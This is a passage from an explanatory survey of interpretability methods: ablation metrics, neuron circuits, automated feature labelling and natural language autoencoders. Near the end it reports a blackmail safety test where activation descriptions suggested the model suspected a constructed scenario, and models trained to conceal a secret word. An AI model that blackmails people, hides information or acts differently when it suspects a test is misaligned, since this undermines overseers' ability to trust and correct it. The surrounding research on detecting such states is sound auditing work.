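Researchers can ablate a part by setting it to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a set of inputs (mean ablation). Suppose a neuron has a value of 5.3 after plural subjects and 4.7 after singular ones, with an average of 5.0. After "The parents", zero ablation removes the whole 5.3, most of which has nothing to do with grammatical number, and may put the model in a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. Mean ablation changes 5.3 to 5.0, so it removes only what distinguishes plural subjects from the average. The sentences used for the average must include both singular and plural subjects. If all the subjects were plural, the average would be 5.3 and the ablation would change nothing.

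A circuit should pass two tests. The behavior should survive when everything outside the circuit is off, and it should disappear when the circuit itself is off. Let $m(M)$ be the average measure for the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ the average with every part ablated, $m(C)$ the average with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $m(M \setminus C)$ the average with only the rest intact. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

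Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.4 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then $(3.6 - 0.4) / (4.0 - 0.4)$, or 0.89. If ablating the circuit leaves a difference of 0.6, completeness is $(0.6 - 0.4) / (4.0 - 0.4)$, or 0.06. The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness.

The second test detects circuits that are sufficient but not necessary. If a model has two routes to the right verb, either of which is enough, a circuit containing only one of them could have a faithfulness near 1. Ablating that circuit would leave the other route working, so the completeness score would also be near 1. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the parts outside the circuit made the right answer less likely.

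### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Finding the circuit by ablating parts one at a time would take far too long. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model that Arora and colleagues studied, has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 at every token position. Researchers therefore estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient, which measures how fast $m$ changes as the neuron's value changes. If $v(x)$ is the neuron's value on the original sentence and $v(x')$ its value on the changed one, its attribution score is roughly

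$$\text{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

A neuron with values of 2.0 and 0.5 on the two sentences and a gradient of 0.3 scores (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. A neuron with the same value on both sentences scores zero, however active it is.

A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so a common method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two values. Arora and colleagues used ten steps and compared this method with RelP, which needs only one gradient. RelP takes it from a copy of the model, similar to the one behind an attribution graph, with the attention patterns, rescaling factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity frozen. In Llama, each neuron's value is a product of two numbers that both depend on the input, so RelP also halves the gradient to avoid double counting. For the product 2 × 3, multiplying each factor by its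 gradient gives 6 twice, for a total of 12, and halving the gradient makes the total 6.

For each type of sentence, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their average score on 300 pairs and kept the top $k$. They then mean-ablated all the other neurons and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. They did the same with other units, including SAE features and the coordinates of the vector that each MLP block writes to the residual stream.

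With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as SAE feature circuits. With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect.

This seems to contradict Marks and colleagues' results on the much smaller Pythia-70M, where fewer than 100 features explained most of the behavior, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But the two groups counted different units. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an MLP output, an attention output or the residual stream. Arora and colleagues counted the values inside the MLP, before they are multiplied by $W_{down}$. The model and the attribution method also differed, but the 100-fold gap in Arora and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the choice of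 unit explains much of the difference between the results.

The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism for agreement, because attention heads carry information from the subject to the verb. The test ablates only neurons, so those heads keep working. The held-out sentences follow the same four templates as the others, so the scores don't show whether the circuit handles agreement in ordinary prose.

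A circuit with high faithfulness can also be too large for a person to interpret. Marks and colleagues wanted to explain one of their circuits feature by feature, so they raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left. In their account, the model detects the subject's number and then carries it past the relative clause. This is persuasive, but the 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, so the account covers about a fifth of the behavior.

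### The same experiment without pairs

For many interesting behaviors, nobody knows enough to write contrast pairs. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only the original sentences. They replaced the changed sentence with a baseline of zero, so the RelP score became

$$\text{Attr}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units under integrated gradients, and RelP again needed fewer neurons. The overall results also held in evaluations with zero ablation.

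The unpaired experiment removed the prompt with "the parent", but it still needed human input. Arora and colleagues kept the same evaluation, which measures the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Someone who knew grammar had to choose "is" as the alternative to "are", and that choice makes the experiment about number. If they had chosen "were" instead, the same prompts would have produced a circuit for tense. The score used to select neurons also depends on this choice, because it contains the same $m$.

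In another experiment in the same paper, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using the sum of the model's five highest logits as the target. An operator who saw only code numbers could compute this sum by sorting and adding, without being told that "Austin" is the correct answer.

In a contrast pair, a neuron that is equally active on both inputs automatically gets a score of zero. Without contrast pairs, the researchers had to remove by hand twelve neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions but carried no information about the task. An operator with code numbers could have removed them just as well by counting how often each neuron appears, but could not have written the 50 questions about state capitals. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up, automates the tracing and the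 later grouping and description, but still uses a set of questions about capitals that people chose.

### One task, several mechanisms

Circuit searches usually average attribution scores over all the examples of a task. This makes sense only if the model handles all the examples in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task is "a human-defined concept", which the model's computation need not match.

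They tested what happens when the assumption is false by mixing two unrelated tasks in equal parts. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which each prompt lists several objects with the box that holds each one, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of the connections between components:

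| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does as well as the separate ones or better, and 98% of its connections come from one or both of them. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's two high scores might conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

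The same problem arises within single tasks. Rai and colleagues varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the other variants. In only 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on each other's examples. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. A circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 for that item but only 0.27 for the eighth.

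Subject-verb agreement may be a milder case. Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of their features. These circuits overlapped less with the ones for sentences where the verb directly follows its subject. One grammatical rule covers all of these sentences, but Pythia-70M seems to process them somewhat differently.

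As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose clustering the examples before averaging, according to which connections matter on each one. The clustering uses no task labels, and an operator with code numbers could run it. They treat the resulting clusters as hypotheses and check whether the circuits have different patterns of faithfulness. But the operator still starts from examples that come with a right answer and a wrong one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also starts from individual prompts, finds a circuit for each one, and combines the circuits according to a threshold for how much they must agree.

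### Having a language model mark up the prompt

Averaging also requires each token position to play the same role in every prompt. This is true in a template, but in freer text the third token might be a subject in one sentence and a preposition in the next. Many methods avoid this problem by adding up a component's scores over all positions, which can hide important effects. For example, a connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero.

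Haklay and colleagues instead divide each prompt into spans that play the same role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the span "war" gets the label "Subject", and so does the longer span "Black Plague" in another prompt. Doing this by hand is tedious and requires knowledge of both the task and the model, so they used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define the spans and then mark them in every prompt. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o made too many errors to meet the researchers' standard of valid markings on at least 90% of the prompts.

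Claude's first attempts were not ideal because it had the text but no information about how the model under study processed it. In the example about the war, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. Haklay and colleagues then used gradients to compute which tokens most influenced the model's answer, and gave Claude the result as a row of ones and zeros. With this information, Claude split the year into its first two and last two digits, as the human experts had done. Circuits based on these spans were about as faithful as circuits based on human markings, and slightly more faithful in one of the tests on Llama-3-8B.

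An operator who had only code numbers would get the same gradients, and in this case the gradients worked better than reading the text. But they couldn't show that "war" and "Black Plague" play the same role. Claude's part of the work still depends on meaning, even though no person had to do it.

### Finding behaviors that nobody has named

In all these experiments, a person started with a behavior in mind. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that language models learn skills in separate chunks, which they call quanta. They tried to list a model's quanta automatically, without choosing a behavior first.

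Their method clusters individual predictions. For each token in a text, they compute the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to all its weights. If two predictions depend on the same machinery, changing the same weights should affect both, so the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ should point in similar directions. The similarity between two predictions is

$$S_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)$$

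The similarity between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A standard algorithm then divides the predictions into clusters.

Michaud and colleagues used this method to sort 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters. A small Pythia model had predicted each token correctly, with a probability above about 90%. In most clusters the model was predicting the same token every time, which would be trivial on its own, but after reading the clusters the researchers concluded that the reason for the prediction was usually the same too. A few clusters were more abstract, such as one in which the model was continuing numbered sequences and the predicted tokens were different numbers.

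Every step before people read the examples passes the token-renaming test, since it uses only losses, gradients and angles. A check of the theory also passes. The theory predicted that cluster sizes would fall off with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But this check can't show that any one cluster is a skill. To judge that, people read examples and found that "many, though not all" made sense. Michaud and colleagues call the method neither very principled nor scalable, and they admit that its assumption that each prediction uses only one skill is probably unrealistic.

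Marks and colleagues combined this kind of clustering with a circuit search. They clustered up to 100,000 of Pythia-70M's predictions by gradients, activations or the estimated effects of SAE features, depending on the version. For each cluster, they then looked for the features that most affected the probability of the actual next token, using zero ablation as the baseline. This method doesn't require a changed sentence or a wrong answer for comparison. It produced thousands of circuits without anyone choosing the behaviors by hand.

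Most of these circuits have no labels, so the researchers read a few closely to interpret them. One cluster again involved continuing a numbered sequence, and another involved predicting "to" before a verb. The circuits revealed at least two mechanisms behind what looked like one behavior in each cluster. In the second cluster, one mechanism handles phrases like "They were excited to", and the other handles phrases like "They asked us to", where an object comes just before "to".

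Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of such clusters an important open problem. Part of it could be done numerically, using an approach similar to Rai and colleagues', by testing whether a circuit found on one half of a cluster works on the other half and fails on other clusters. This would show whether the examples in the cluster share a distinct mechanism, but not that the cluster is about infinitives or whether it matters.

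### Changing the answer to 36 + 59

Ablation can also test the more specific claim that one group of features carries one piece of information. Addition suits this test because the information is exact. Ameisen and colleagues computed an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One path computes the final digit, starting from features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9. Other paths estimate the rough size of the sum. The paths meet near the output, where "about 92" and "ends in 5" together give 95.

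In between are features that respond to a combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show why some such step is necessary. A feature's input before its activation function is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so if $f(x, y)$ is that input,

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature is active when its input is positive, and each of the two numbers being added contributes separately to that input. The feature's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same numbers in the same positions. If the feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the feature must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

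To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their original values, then recorded the new answer. This is a harsher change than ablation, which would set the features to zero. It also puts the model in an unusual state, because these features are never negative in normal use.

Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit the same. The features along the final-digit path weakened, while those for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact, as expected from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues note that 8 is also the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that separate paths handle the last digit and the size,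 but not the explanation of which digit replaces the missing one, and the researchers warn against reading much into it.

The prediction is that the last digit will change and the tens digit will not. Anyone who can read numbers can check this, without judging whether 98 "seems related" to a missing 6. The step still isn't quite structural, because if the outputs were shown as code numbers, the operator would see one arbitrary code change to another and could not tell that the two answers share a tens digit.

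Arora and colleagues used the same property of addition to search for neurons systematically. They gave Llama all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and labeled each one by the last digit of its answer. For each digit, they looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated the sums that end in that digit from the rest. They measured the separation on a scale where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect. For all ten digits, they found neurons that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. As a control, they also labeled the sums by their remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

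A formula produced all these labels, so no one had to read or interpret the prompts. To run the same search on code numbers, an operator would need only a table that gives the value of each number's code.

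## Naming features

In the addition experiment, a formula supplied the labels, because every sum has a last digit. Most features have no such labels, and training gives each one only a number. To learn whether feature 20,455 responds to rivers, commas or expressions of doubt, someone has to look at the texts on which it is active.

### Collecting texts and proposing a label

The standard procedure is to collect evidence about a feature, propose a label, and score the label on new texts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that uses language models to propose and score labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. Even with that much text, 15% of the 131,000 features in an average layer's dictionary were never active, and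 another 15% were active 200 times or fewer.

For each feature, a labeling model, Llama 3.1 70B, then received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Markers set off the active tokens, and a list of their coefficients followed each excerpt. The model had to reply with one short description of what the excerpts had in common. A million labels made this way cost about $200.

Excerpts show what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the output. To see which tokens the feature promotes most, the operator can multiply its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and sort the vocabulary by the resulting scores. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a labeling method for Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, that also shows these tokens to the labeling model. The older label for one Gemma-2-2B feature mixed places, political words and code. The feature's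 top promoted tokens were all cities, and its new label is "cities".

For another feature, the promoted tokens did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the older method, had labeled it "citation numbers". Lin's method also lists the token right after the most active one in each text. That token was "8" every time, so the label is now "say 8".

Collecting all of this is structural. An operator who saw only code numbers would get the same excerpts and promoted tokens. They could even label the last feature, because "say 7719" is the same rule as "say 8". For the cities, they would have a list of codes that they couldn't summarize.

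### Scoring a label by prediction

A plausible label can be wrong, so the next step is to test whether it predicts when the feature is active. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a label for a neuron. A simulator, also a language model, then used the label to predict the neuron's value at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

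Suppose the label is "rivers" and the text is "Last spring the Danube flooded". The neuron's true activations are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the simulator missed the activation on "flooded". Few real labels score this high. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons.

Simulation is expensive because it needs a guess for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed detection scoring, in which the scorer reads a label and several texts and says only whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $590 this way, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), these two approaches dominate current practice.

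A small example shows what a detection score can hide. EleutherAI, a research group, illustrates bad labels with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose we test two labels for it on ten texts:

| Texts | Is the feature active? | Prediction from "the word *stop*" | Prediction from "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with "don't stop" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 with "won't stop" | Yes | Yes | No |
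| 2 with "bus stop" | No | Yes | No |
| 3 without "stop" | No | No | No |

The score averages the accuracy on active and inactive texts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active texts recognized}}{\text{all active texts}} + \frac{\text{inactive texts rejected}}{\text{all inactive texts}}\right)$$

The first label is too broad and scores ½(5/5 + 3/5) = 0.8. The second is too narrow and scores ½(3/5 + 5/5), which is also 0.8.

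The tie depends on the two texts about bus stops. If we drew the inactive texts at random from a large corpus, hardly any would contain "stop". The broad label would then score 1.0, and the narrow one would stay at 0.8. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest taking inactive texts from features with similar directions, which would supply texts like the two about bus stops.

The score a useless label gets also depends on the mix of texts. *SAEBench* (2025) tests each label on 14 texts, ten random and four drawn from those that activate the feature. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right on the ten random ones, so a raw accuracy of 0.71 is no evidence that a label is useful. Heap and colleagues found that labels can score well even on features of an untrained network.

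In a third method, fuzzing, a scorer uses the label to judge whether the feature is active on exactly the tokens marked in a text. Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply. One label described linking verbs that add details about a subject, often in formal or descriptive prose. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognized a marked "is", but only 0.43 on detection, because the label doesn't narrow down which sentences count. People's ratings of how well labels fit particular texts correlated best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

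All of these scores depend on how a model interprets what it reads, which leaves room for judgment. Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt includes a sample label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", with sample answers. In those answers, a text about a tackle and a guard matches the label, but one about a defensive end does not. I can't find an interpretation of the label that gives both answers.

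### Finding the text that does not belong

A low score may mean that the feature is incoherent or only that its label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, rule out the second possibility by testing features without labels. Their intruder test is the odd-one-out task that Cao and colleagues used on pieces of weight matrices. A judge sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature to a similar degree, and has to pick the intruder, which doesn't activate it at all.

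Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the texts with the strongest activity. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs but were somewhat lower on most features.

The test does not use a label, but how much understanding it requires depends on the feature. Suppose the four active texts mention the Danube, the Nile, an estuary and a ferry crossing, and the fifth is about tax law. An operator who saw only code numbers in place of tokens would probably have to guess which text was the odd one out. If the feature responded to one fixed token, the same operator could get every trial right by looking for a code that four of the texts share.

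Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that doesn't need a capable reader. They used a very small model to turn each text into a vector, then checked whether the texts that activated the feature lay close together. The method is fast, but its scores were mostly close to chance, and their correlation with the human scores was only 0.48.

### How much a labeler has to know

Labels can be graded by the knowledge needed to write them:

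| Grade | Example of a label | What the labeler must know | Possible with code numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token | The token "8" | How to tell tokens apart | Yes |
| Position or repetition | Copies what followed the last occurrence of this token | The order of the tokens | Yes |
| Word family | "color", "colors", "coloring" | Which forms belong to one word | Only by guessing from patterns of use |
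| Topic | Rivers | Something about the world | No |
| State of mind or intention | The speaker wants to mislead | What people believe and want | No |

The operator can describe a feature of the second grade without knowing what the tokens mean. Suppose code 71 is followed by 940 early in a text, and when 71 comes up again, a feature promotes 940. If the feature does the same with any other pair, the operator can write down the rule and test it on random sequences of codes. The next grade is harder. "Color" and "colors" might become 1208 and 33017. The operator may notice that these two codes occur in similar surroundings, but that doesn't show they are forms of the same word, because the codes for "red" and "blue" also occur in similar surroundings.

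Counting how common these grades are requires labels in a fixed format. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (October 2025) introduced a small structured language for this in *Semantic Regexes*. They looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added a component to the language whenever they met a recurring pattern. Its three basic components correspond to three of the grades above. `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color", `[:lexeme color:]` matches all forms of the word, and `[:field color:]` matches "red", "blue" and other colors. Components can follow one another, as in `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, and a context can restrict them to, say, texts about politics.

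GPT-4o-mini wrote labels in this language for 1,000 features per layer, from one dictionary for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B. Single-component labels were more common in early layers. In later layers, labels were longer, the share of lexemes was lower and the share of fields was higher. The grades that need knowledge of the world therefore cover more of the features in later layers, and an operator without concepts could name the fewest features there.

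These are counts of labels, though, and a different labeling model might have assigned other components to the same features. The language also lacks distinctions at both ends of the scale. It has no component for repetition, and it would describe a feature for deceit with a field or a context, just as it would a feature for rivers.

The structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary sentences and much shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for one of the standard methods. They were also more stable. When Boggust and colleagues labeled the same feature repeatedly from different samples of the texts that activate it, the structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that write ordinary English.

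A simpler label can also be more accurate. One GPT-2 feature is active on forms of "expected to". Its English label added that the phrase "is frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction". In a study with 24 AI experts, a participant who read this label had to write a sentence that would *not* activate the feature. The participant wrote "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to", which mentions the phrase without anticipating anything, but the feature was strongly active on it. The label `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` leaves out the remark about anticipation that led to this mistake.

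### How labels go wrong

How an operator samples the active texts tends to bias the labels. If the operator gives the labeling model only the strongest examples, the label often fits those and misses the rest. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that was labeled this way as "buffer", in the sense of something that separates or protects. A wider sample showed that the feature is also active on "buff" and on Buffy, the television heroine. Broadening the label to match raised its detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

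A wide sample can also make the pattern harder to find. Another feature's strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and a label based on them scored 0.89. Given a random sample of active texts, the labeling model produced a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54. No sampling rule is best for both features, but across more than 500 features, sampling from the whole range gave better scores on average.

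Tests that start from the label catch overly broad labels more reliably than detection does. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses an input score, for which a language model reads a label and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers then run all ten through the model under study and compare the feature's activity on the two sets. If the label "the word *stop*" is too broad, for example, the language model might write a sentence about a bus stop that does not activate the feature.

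A label can also perfectly describe the inputs that activate a feature and still miss what the feature does. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The neuron might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "periods" would predict its activity equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, also from 2023, tested GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates. Intervening on the neurons as if they carried the concepts in their labels had little or no causal effect.

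Some features are much easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation but has no simple input description. To score a label that describes effects, they strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability a second model assigns to the label. Features with poor input labels scored slightly higher on this test than features with good ones, so some features that look meaningless when described by their inputs can probably be described by their effects.

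### People and models as labelers

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person scored about the same. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still generally found human labels more reliable, and used automatic labels only as an occasional starting point for their attribution graphs.

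These results can be reconciled because they involve different uses of labels. Paulo and colleagues measured how well a label predicts a feature's activity, with a language model as the scorer. Ameisen and colleagues needed labels that explain a feature's role in one computation, and they could also look at which other features it was connected to. A label can predict activity well and still be useless for explaining that role, as "citation numbers" would be in a graph where the relevant label is "say 8".

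The labeling models in Paulo and colleagues' comparison date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so I expect the gap has narrowed further. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports similar evidence for a later step, finding that groups of features chosen by a model were as interpretable as those chosen by people.

A labeling model replaces the person but still uses concepts learned from human writing, and the intruder test gives some evidence that its success depends on them. Llama 3.1 8B got 27% right on that test, barely above chance, while people got 65%. It received the same texts with the same markings as the larger models but lacked the ability to recognize what the texts had in common.

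### Labels from a database of proteins

In protein models, feature labels can come from biologists' records instead of a reader's impression or a language model. In InterPLM, Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model whose tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They compared each feature's activity with Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have recorded what the parts of a protein do, such as which stretch binds a metal. Some features matched a concept in the database, but others did not.

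Matching a feature to an entry takes only arithmetic. An operator who knows no biology can compare the positions where the feature is active with the positions that carry a given entry, and copy the name of the best match. This works because biologists have already identified what is at those positions, so it can only name what they have recorded. An unmatched feature may be noise, or it may track something real that nobody has recorded, and the comparison doesn't show which.

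An intruder test can help a little, since it doesn't need an existing entry. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied one to 141 features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The judge did better than chance on 61 of them at the 5% significance level, which about seven would pass by luck alone. It found no reliable pattern in the other 80. The sample covered only features of low to medium frequency, so the proportion may not hold for the whole dictionary.

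### Turning an activation straight into text

All these methods label one feature at a time. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with the dictionary and had a model describe the whole activation in English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

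$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. It learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. In three Claude models, the descriptions came to preserve 60 to 80% of the variance.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable. If we replaced every token with a code number, the reconstruction could be just as good. The descriptions are in English because of how training begins. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize many passages, then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of each passage. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. An NLA therefore gets its human concepts from the summaries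 and from the copied model's training, before anyone reads a description.

Some evidence shows that the descriptions capture states that affect the model's output. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme that the model was about to use. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added the difference at a high enough strength, about half of the completions switched to the new rhyme.

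The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description for a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more often true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as the criterion. A good reconstruction proves that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it accurately describes what the activation does. For example, if a verbalizer repeated the original passage word for word, the reconstructor, a copy of the same model, could recompute the activation quite well, and we would have learned nothing about what the model computed from the passage.

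Chalnev's independent version of the method supports the objection. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions were specific enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mostly as a sign that the method's two halves worked together.

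The problem is most serious for labels of the highest grade. In a safety test where Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, it declined without saying that it suspected a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe what the model believes, so they made the prompts more realistic and found that such descriptions became rarer. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same change would occur in a state that merely tracks how artificial a prompt looks. I agree that the experiment can't establish a belief, but a signal of artificiality would still be useful to an auditor.

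The newest results support the worry about the objective. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the method behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written. This may be because details that help an auditor don't help the reconstructor enough.

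One remedy was a short final training phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false. The remedy also adds another semantic step, since the language model has to read the original text and decide which claims about it are true.

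Even so, the descriptions can reveal information the model can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book excerpt and the age of a blogger, using 32 versions of the prompt. With almost every version, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. Qwen's activations contained more of them than its answers showed.

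*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in activations between paired models. Each pair consisted of an original model and a version that had learned to conceal a secret word. For most pairs, the description revealed the word.

### Concepts that have no word

Each of these methods gives its findings in existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this can't be enough, because machines form concepts that people don't have. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move greatly surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues say that people still don't understand the general idea behind it.

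People may still be able to learn such concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters, although no words for them existed. If a language model had a similar feature, a labeling model would likely give it the nearest available word. That label would probably get a mediocre score, and the feature would look like noise. The intruder test would be fairer because a judge can sometimes see that four examples belong together without being able to say why, which is one of Paulo and Belrose's reasons for dropping the label.

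Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if a long enough description can express anything. They compare relying on descriptions to living without the word "house" and having to describe one each time. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". They warn that familiar words can mislead. When researchers called a unit in an early language model the "sentiment neuron", the name suggested that its concept matched the human one. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", would remind readers that the two probably differ.

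Researchers don't yet know how often language models have concepts that people have no words for. The best examples of such concepts come from board games such as chess, which AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. A language model instead learns from what people have written, so more of its concepts may already have names. But people have never needed words for many of the regularities that help predict the next token.

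Hewitt and colleagues propose teaching a model new words by training only the embeddings of those words and keeping the model's existing weights fixed. One of their words stands for the model's own concept of a good response, and people can use it in prompts to see what the model produces. They concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A new word starts out much like the number that every feature in a dictionary already has, and people still have to learn what it means from examples.

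## Grouping features into larger units

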